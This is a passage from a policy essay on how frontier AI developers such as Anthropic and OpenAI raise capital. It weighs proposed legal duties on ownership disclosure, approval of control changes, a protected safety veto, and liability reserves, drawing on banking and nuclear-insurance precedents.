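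Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of computing commitments in Anthropic's October prospectus. Amendments put purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate. Revenue would have to grow by more than half just to cover the average annual computing bill. OpenAI has more than $665 billion of similar commitments.

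Safety doesn't necessarily require all this spending. Dario Amodei has explained that Anthropic must reserve computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it reserves too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may be unable to pay. He says the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario. These are sensible commercial considerations, but they have more to do with how many customers Anthropic can serve than with how much safety research it can do.

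Anthropic also did not need its stock-market listing to survive the year. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found $122 billion in cash and short-term investments on the company's balance sheet, and Mowshowitz puts its total funds at $131 billion out of $141 billion ever raised. Either sum would have covered the $70.7 billion due within twelve months. The listing paid for growth. A developer that grew more slowly would need less capital, but it would also earn less money to train its next model.

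### What investors have accepted

The terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic raised money are the best evidence of what investors will tolerate. The amounts below come mainly from the companies' own announcements, including OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) and Anthropic's statement on its listing (2026). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the final size of OpenAI's spring round and the first part of its autumn round.

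| Round | Amount | Terms on control and returns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Over $100 million, then $1 billion from Microsoft | Nonprofit control; capped returns |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.6 billion | Investors could reclaim it if OpenAI did not convert by October 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $41 billion, led by SoftBank | More than half arrived after the recapitalization |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | $122 billion | The nonprofit appoints the directors; no cap on returns |
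| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | The trust elects most directors; no cap on returns |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion, with up to $9 billion more expected | As in the spring |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $117.6 billion | A minority of the general vote, or no vote; no cap on returns |

OpenAI's 2019 investors accepted severe restrictions. They agreed in writing that the company's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money. But these investors were unusual. They included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, OpenAI called them "mission-aligned", and they supplied very little money by today's standards.

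Larger investors did press for change. They made the right to reclaim $6.6 billion an explicit condition. One reason, according to Fortune (2024), was that the old structure would have given investors none of the financial benefits of AGI, which OpenAI was trying to build. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the company agreed to invest up to $40 billion, including $10 billion it planned to pass on to others. TechInformed reports that SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April 2025. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, two months after OpenAI completed its recapitalization.

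That recapitalization makes it possible to separate control from returns. In December 2024, OpenAI had said that investors needed conventional shares, and it had also proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The two attorneys general let it issue conventional shares and remove the caps on profit, but the nonprofit kept its power to appoint directors, and the mission came first in safety decisions. Investors still provided capital. SoftBank committed another $30 billion, for an expected total of $64.6 billion and a stake of about 13% (*Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, wrote that closing the recapitalization gave the company "the ability to keep pushing the frontier of AI".

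OpenAI was therefore probably right that investors would not supply such sums under a cap on returns. It was wrong, or at least premature, to suggest that the nonprofit also had to give up control. However, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so investors may have expected the nonprofit to interfere little. Nobody knows whether they would have bought shares as readily if the nonprofit had often blocked the company's products.

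### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic sold the public $91.6 billion of new shares that together carry less than half of the general vote. It also sold $26.0 billion of shares without a general vote to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, at the same price of $83 a share. The equal price suggests that votes were not worth much to those companies, but they had other reasons to buy. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing power, and the nonvoting shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

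Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. The company had proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but it raised the offering to 980 million at $83, and the underwriters took another 147 million. The market was also booming. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) notes that SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in June. Investors who fear missing a boom may give up protections they would insist on in a weaker market.

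Investors were still willing to fund OpenAI that autumn, but at a lower valuation than it wanted. Sam Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*, and the company sought private money. It considered itself worth $1.5 trillion, but investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By late October it had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) describes the round as a bridge to a listing, which OpenAI now plans for 2027.

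It also matters that the votes Anthropic's shareholders gave up went to the founders, who own so many shares that they lose money when other shareholders do. A public official or a safety organisation with the same votes would not lose money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is closer to that case because it has no financial stake. Investors accepted the Trust, but they may not expect it to cost them much, since it has never publicly overruled Anthropic's managers.

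Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Tully reported in October that the market expected a valuation of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, but the offering price implied about $1.5 trillion. Governance is only one possible reason for the difference, as Anthropic had also reported a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter.

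Even if Anthropic's governance caused the whole gap between $2.0 trillion and $1.5 trillion, the company would still have raised its $117.6 billion by selling a third more shares. Existing owners would have minded the extra dilution. Restrictions on control can make capital more expensive without cutting it off, but people who argue for leaving developers alone often treat higher costs as a loss of access.

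### Duties of conduct and limits on ownership

Laws that require a developer to publish a safety framework, report incidents or hire an auditor regulate its conduct but don't change its shares, voting rights or profits. A law that capped returns, barred certain owners or gave an official a seat on the board would change what investors were buying. The claim that investors demand control and returns therefore applies directly only to laws of this second kind.

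Experience in 2026 supports the distinction. OpenAI and Anthropic raised more than $300 billion between them in the eleven months after California's SB 53 took effect. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, Illinois had also enacted its audit requirement and the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers. These laws may have affected the price, but they clearly did not stop the companies from raising capital. A listed company's disclosure duties are much more detailed than SB 53's, but Anthropic chose to take them on to gain access to public investors, who are more willing to buy shares when the law requires the seller to tell them the truth.

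Illinois's audits have not begun, so their cost is unknown. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion is a deliberately high guess at what a private body overseeing frontier AI would cost. If five developers shared it equally, each would pay $260 million a year. That is 0.4% of the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes over twelve months, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

Duties that require safeguards could cost more than duties that require only paperwork. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. If a law required similar monitoring for a tenth of Anthropic's computing, Anthropic's total computing bill would rise by 2%, or roughly $1.4 billion a year. Delaying a release would also cost money. Anthropic's revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so if a new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a 30-day wait for test results would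 cost some $550 million. The loss would probably be smaller if every competitor also had to wait, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

Investors have more reason to fear an order to stop selling a model than any other conduct rule. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in seven large computing contracts, so it would have to keep paying while its revenue fell. A 90-day order against a model that earned half of Anthropic's revenue would cost it more than $8 billion. A company with well over $200 billion in reserve could survive that, but a smaller developer with the same kind of contracts and little cash might go bankrupt, and its lenders would charge more in advance for the risk. This is a serious argument for clear criteria and quick judicial review, but a poor one against requiring developers to publish a risk assessment.

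Ownership limits could cost far more. For example, a rule that no investor may hold more than 10% of a developer would have forced OpenAI to find other buyers for three percentage points of SoftBank's expected stake, worth about $25 billion at the company's spring valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI might have found them in a boom, but it could not have counted on doing so in a slump. A cap on returns would be riskier still, given how hard investors worked to remove the last one.

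### Foreign rivals, newcomers and outdated rules

Reporting and auditing requirements would do little to help foreign rivals, although companies and officials often object that domestic rules would benefit them, especially those in China. A developer that can commit $900 billion to computing can pay for an audit without losing its lead. The EU's rules also cover foreign companies that sell their models there, so a rival cannot avoid every duty by keeping its headquarters elsewhere.

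Long delays are different because they can give rivals time to catch up. If an American developer leads by four months, it loses a quarter of its lead by waiting one month while a rival does not have to wait. Legislators can reduce that loss by letting testing begin before a model is finished, or by reserving long delays for models that fail their tests, but they cannot eliminate it without an agreement between countries. Whether a month's delay is justified depends on how dangerous the model is, and a developer whose revenue depends on the release is badly placed to make that judgment alone.

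Others worry that regulation protects the leading companies. Fixed costs weigh more on small firms. The developer in the earlier example, which earned about $267 million a year, could not pay a $260 million share of an oversight budget. Thresholds and fees that rise with revenue largely solve this problem, and the laws now in force exempt small companies from most duties. Computing is a much higher barrier for newcomers than compliance. Private approval by officials, which OpenAI needed for GPT-5.6, could be worse for newcomers than a published rule, because a newcomer has fewer contacts in government and no way of knowing what it must prove.

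The objection that rules quickly become outdated is strongest against numbers written into a statute. A hundredfold cap on returns seemed generous in 2019. An investor who bought in when the business was worth $3 billion, and was not diluted by later share issues, would have reached the cap at $300 billion, less than a quarter of the value OpenAI sought in November 2026. A law that fixed the cap in 2019 would now be blocking new investment or, on another view, sending an enormous surplus to the public. A duty to publish test results becomes outdated more slowly because the developer can change the tests without a change in the law.

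Private arrangements also become outdated. OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might update its structure as the world changed, and it later did so in ways that favoured investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared its December 2024 plan would let the business become a "normal company". Two attorneys general then made OpenAI keep more of the old structure than it had proposed.

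## Statutory rules on ownership and capital

Current laws let a frontier developer choose its owners, rewrite its purpose, and spend money it might one day owe to victims. Teodora Groza makes the main argument for going further in a May 2026 article for Verfassungsblog. She argues that rules about AI products come too late to influence what a company researches, how much risk it accepts and when it slows down, and that voluntary structures give way under commercial pressure. The strongest remedy she suggests is a golden share, a special share that would give a public authority a direct say in governance decisions.

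This argument is weaker than it seems, because a law can regulate what a company does internally without regulating its shares. The state laws do this when they cover a developer's internal use of its models. Rules on ownership and capital are worth the extra burden only where rules on conduct fail. That can happen when the people who made a promise sell the company or delete its stated purpose, or when a company causes more harm than it can pay for.

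Elon Musk's xAI is an example of a company that dropped its public-benefit purpose. It incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, committed to a positive impact on society and the environment. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its impact. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing Nevada records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. At that time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission, in an early lawsuit that he later withdrew. xAI did not announce the change, and no official had to approve it. There is no public evidence that investors asked for it, although xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in May 2024.

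A legislature that wanted to close these gaps could adopt four duties, worded roughly like this:

1. **Disclosure.** A large frontier developer shall publish the name of everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It shall also publish every agreement that lets an investor, lender or supplier appoint directors, veto decisions, withhold promised money or demand money back.
2. **Approval.** Nobody may acquire control of a large frontier developer, and no such developer may delete or weaken the public purpose in its charter, without the agency's written consent. The agency shall decide within 90 days, on published criteria, and give reasons.
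3. **Protected veto.** A large frontier developer shall give a person with no financial stake in it the power to block a release or a change of purpose on safety grounds. Only a court may remove that person, and only for unfitness.
4. **Reserves.** A large frontier developer shall hold insurance or separate reserves of a set amount against catastrophic harm. It shall also contribute, up to a limit, when another developer causes harm beyond its own cover.

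### Disclosing owners and special rights

Securities law already imposes most of the disclosure duty on listed companies, and on some unlisted ones. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, the rule for unlisted companies, originally applied to those with 500 shareholders and more than $1 million in assets. In 2012 Congress raised the threshold to $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who are not accredited (broadly, wealthy or professional) investors, and excluded most employees' shares from the count. Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, points out that a company with 200 institutional investors and a $500 billion valuation therefore has no duty to report. She would add triggers for the duty based on measures such as valuation or revenue, without making the company list its shares.

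Investors seem to like mandatory disclosure rules. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, studied a law that extended disclosure requirements to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies outperformed those of comparable unaffected companies by 11.5% to 22.1%. The companies were far smaller than today's AI developers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that disclosure deters investors.

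The effect on safety would be indirect, and Moini does not present her proposal as a safety measure. But special rights can explain a board's decisions. For example, the public learned from news reports that OpenAI's 2024 investors could reclaim their money if the company did not convert. Among the leading developers, the duty would currently add most at OpenAI, which has not listed its shares.

New York requires developers to disclose their ownership, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) counts among the state's important additions to California's approach. Developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands. They do not have to list investors' special rights, but the text published by the New York State Senate requires a statement to contain "all the information required by the office"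 that administers the law. The office could therefore probably ask for that information without new legislation.

A lawsuit might weaken all such duties. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, argues that a California law requiring summaries of training data violates its right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on appeal could threaten other transparency laws. A list of shareholders should be easier to defend than a description of training methods, because securities law has long required companies to disclose their owners.

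### Approving a change of control or purpose

A 1978 federal law requires this kind of permission for buying into a bank. Anyone who wants to acquire 25% of a bank's voting shares, and in many cases 10%, must give the regulator 60 days' notice, and the regulator can refuse because of the buyer's finances, competence or integrity. American banks have kept raising private capital under this rule for almost half a century, though moving faster than rivals matters much less to a bank's value than to an AI developer's.

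The purpose half of the duty resembles state review of nonprofit hospitals. In California, a nonprofit hospital needs the attorney general's written consent before it sells itself to a for-profit company. The attorney general normally has 90 days to decide and can attach conditions, such as keeping an emergency room open. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general set up similar oversight of one company, but its memorandum requires only that California's attorney general be notified, not that he consent.

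Such reviews can drive buyers away. In 2015 California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, approved the sale of six struggling Catholic hospitals to Prime Healthcare on condition that it keep most of them open for ten years. Prime called the conditions too burdensome and withdrew its offer, worth about $843 million. The hospitals found another investor but went bankrupt in 2018. They had been losing money for years and might have failed under Prime too, but the case shows that conditions meant to protect an organization's purpose can deter the investment needed to fund it.

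It is also unclear how much the reviews protect patients. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted with similar ones that did not. The converted hospitals became more profitable, and their patients were no more likely to die. Regulators' conditions may have prevented harm, or the change of legal form may have mattered less than critics feared.

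The duty would have required xAI to seek approval before dropping its public benefit. It would not have covered a developer that never adopted one, and it might discourage founders from doing so. A legislature could avoid that by setting a minimum public purpose in law for every large developer. The agency would also need narrow criteria for approval, such as whether a buyer will honour existing safety commitments and can afford to. Without them, approval could become another form of the unpublished licensing that developers experienced in June 2026.

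### A veto that stockholders cannot remove

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the company's trust. OpenAI and California's attorney general could agree to end the memorandum that protects the power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt releases. A statutory veto would remain in force after either step.

The nearest working precedent is the golden share. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14 billion in June 2025, it accepted a share that lets the American president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transferring production abroad. Even with that veto in place, it promised to invest $11 billion by 2028. A large investor will therefore accept a permanent veto when it knows which decisions the veto covers. Investors in an AI developer would find a veto over any unsafe release much harder to price.

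European governments would have to draft a golden share carefully. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice rejected French and Portuguese schemes because they gave officials too much discretion and so restricted the free movement of capital. On the same day it upheld Belgium's special rights over a gas company and a pipeline company. The Belgian rules set precise criteria and allowed the companies to go to court.

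A protected veto would entrench founders if the law froze companies' present charters, because that would also preserve the single share that gives Anthropic's founders a majority of the general vote. The draft wording avoids this by protecting only someone with no financial stake, which excludes the founders. It could still entrench a bad guardian. Jesse Fried's argument for letting investors dismiss guardians is strongest on this point, because a court would remove only someone clearly unfit, and a timid or gullible guardian might stay for years. Fixed terms would help, as long as neither the executives nor the investors chose the successor.

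Tallarita argues that no company at the cutting edge can compete under too many predetermined constraints. A veto is less rigid than the detailed contract he had in mind, because it lets the directors run the company and the guardian judge each release on its facts. But a veto has little value if the guardian never learns of a danger, so a legislature would have to combine it with audits or a right to see internal test results.

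### The nuclear liability pool

American nuclear law has combined compulsory insurance with a shared fund for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how it pays the public after an accident:

1. The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of private insurance, for which the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million.
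2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. That adds $15.0 billion, for a total of $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a permitted surcharge.
3. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.
4. Beyond the total, the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay for the rest.

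In exchange for this limit, reactor owners accept all liability for damage to the public and, after a severe release, give up most of their legal defences. The Congressional Research Service calls the limit crucial to establishing the commercial industry. Investors therefore accepted compulsory insurance together with a cap on their losses, and the precedent does not show that they would have accepted the insurance alone.

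Critics call the cap a subsidy, with some justification. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each reactor would count as a separate incident in the shared layer.

No American accident has needed the second layer. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. They were advancing living expenses to evacuated families within days, which is good evidence that the scheme can pay quickly, at least for a small accident. The accident record is poor evidence that the scheme prevents accidents, however, because the same owners also need licences and undergo inspections.

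Bank capital rules have a similar record. Under international standards, a bank must fund at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets with its owners' money, plus a buffer of 2.5%. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021) found no link between higher capital and a lower risk of banking crises in 17 countries since 1870, but economies with better capitalised banks recovered faster. The rules can also reduce investment. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) found that when European regulators raised requirements for some banks in 2011, those banks complied by lending less instead of raising new capital. An AI developer might respond to a reserve duty by buying less computing power, which some supporters of the duty would welcome.

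### How much of a $100 billion loss a developer could pay

Suppose a model causes $100 billion of harm, and courts hold its developer liable for all of it. The table shows what victims would receive from each of two developers if it could turn all its assets into cash. One has assets of $1 billion, and the other has $117 billion, slightly less than Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments when it filed its prospectus.

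| | Developer with $1 billion | Developer with $117 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No other debts | $1 billion (1%) | $100 billion (100%) |
| Suppliers have equal claims of $0.6 billion and $70.7 billion | $0.99 billion (1%) | $68.5 billion (69%) |
| No other debts, and a pool of nuclear size pays first | $16.5 billion (17%) | $100 billion (100%) |

The second row uses the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owed within twelve months, and a proportionate debt for the smaller company. At the end of June 2026, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Even a developer that rich might leave almost a third of the harm unpaid, because in bankruptcy suppliers without collateral generally share what is left with the victims. A separate reserve that only victims could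 claim would help, because suppliers could not take a share of it.

Limited assets also weaken a developer's reason to be careful. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. It would prevent an expected $1 billion in harm to the public, so it is worth buying. The richer developer, if it has no other debts, would save the same $1 billion in expected damages and would buy it. The smaller one can lose at most $1 billion, so it would save only $10 million on average and would be better off financially without the safeguard.

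Stricter liability alone does not solve this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. But it requires no insurance or reserves, and it exempts passive investors, so victims of the smaller developer would still recover 1%. They would recover more if that developer had adapted a richer company's model, because the bill lets victims collect the full amount from any developer responsible for the harm.

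According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, Illinois bill SB 3444 would protect an AI developer from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion of property damage. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before release, whereas nuclear operators had to fund compensation in return for a cap on their liability. The protection would not apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

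### Pricing the risk and admitting newcomers

The most serious objection to compulsory insurance is that nobody knows what it should cost. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic warned investors of liabilities that insurance may not cover. The Next Web quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make developers safer even if they sold them coverage. They base this on cyber insurance, where insurers had little data because most companies kept incidents secret. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers judged customers' security mainly by questionnaire and based most premiums on revenue or industry,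 so better security seldom earned a discount. They also sent lawyers who sometimes discouraged written findings about what had gone wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI and prefer mandatory reporting, which would at least produce data.

This is a strong case against relying on insurers to set safety standards, but a weaker one against requiring developers to be able to pay for accidents. The nuclear pool's second layer works without an estimate of how likely an accident is, because reactor owners contribute only after one happens and the law caps their contributions. Five AI developers could cover $100 billion by promising $20 billion each. If each had to hold the money in bonds paying 4% while its investors expected 10%, the reserve would cost it $1.2 billion a year. For Anthropic, that is about 1% of its average annual computing commitments until 2030, so it is unlikely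 to drive investors away.

But a pool of five is much more fragile than a pool of 95. Each member would have to promise more than 120 times as much as a reactor owner does, and a disaster that led governments to suspend frontier models could ruin several members just when victims needed their money. That is a good reason to require members to set aside reserves in advance instead of promising to pay later.

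An undated memo, *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, is more optimistic about incentives. It argues that insurers can make developers bear part of each loss, charge more for riskier conduct, and supervise developers directly. It concedes that insurance leaves gaps when losses exceed what a developer can pay or affect many companies at once, but maintains that insurance still improves incentives for laboratories with little capital. In the earlier example, an insurer that could verify the $50 million safeguard might make it a condition of cover, which would give the smaller developer a reason to buy the safeguard.

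Compulsory insurance can also work as a licence. Nearly all major oil ports require ships to carry liability insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recounts that in 2012 the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude oil by cutting off their access to this insurance. If no insurer would cover a frontier developer, a strict insurance duty would shut the developer down, even if legislators never decided that its models were too dangerous. Letting developers hold reserves instead of insurance would prevent this only for rich companies.

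A flat reserve requirement would hurt newcomers most, since a developer with $1 billion cannot set aside $20 billion. Nuclear law addresses this problem by adjusting its requirements to reactor size. Reactors below 100 megawatts need at most $74 million of insurance and owe nothing to the shared layer, and the government covers damage above their insurance up to a total of $560 million. Size is a reasonable basis for reactors because a small one holds less radioactive material, but a small company might train a very dangerous model. A better rule for AI would tie the reserve to a model's capabilities, for example by requiring it only for models above a dangerous-capability threshold. A newcomer could then build ordinary models without a reserve, but would need a richer partner or a public guarantee before building the most dangerous kind. This would keep some companies out of the frontier,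 which is a real drawback, but otherwise they could take risks without being able to compensate the victims.

### What legislatures have proposed

Disclosure of owners is the only one of the four duties that legislatures have enacted for frontier developers. New York and Illinois have adopted it, and the FRONTIER Act would extend it nationally. None of these measures expressly requires developers to disclose investors' special rights.

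In 2025 California Assembly member Diane Papan introduced AB 501, which would have stopped nonprofits like OpenAI from restructuring as for-profit companies. That April, months before the attorneys general reached their agreements with OpenAI, she replaced the bill's text with a measure about aircraft.

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission left the requirement out of its 2022 draft directive on AI liability and withdrew the draft in 2025. California already requires companies testing self-driving cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages. Both amounts could cover accidents involving a few people but are too small for a catastrophe. The three state laws on frontier AI, the EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act do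 not require frontier developers to hold reserves, carry insurance or give anyone a veto that stockholders cannot remove.

States could also impose some of these duties more easily than others. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about a company's votes and directors, so California could not easily require a protected veto at a Delaware corporation. Delaware could, but companies can reincorporate in Nevada or, as Tesla did in 2024, in Texas. A veto therefore belongs in federal law, perhaps through the federal charter that Frazier proposes. A state could more easily require reserves and insurance as a condition of doing business there. The FRONTIER Act would probably not prevent such requirements, because its preemption clause covers risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting but does not mention reserves.
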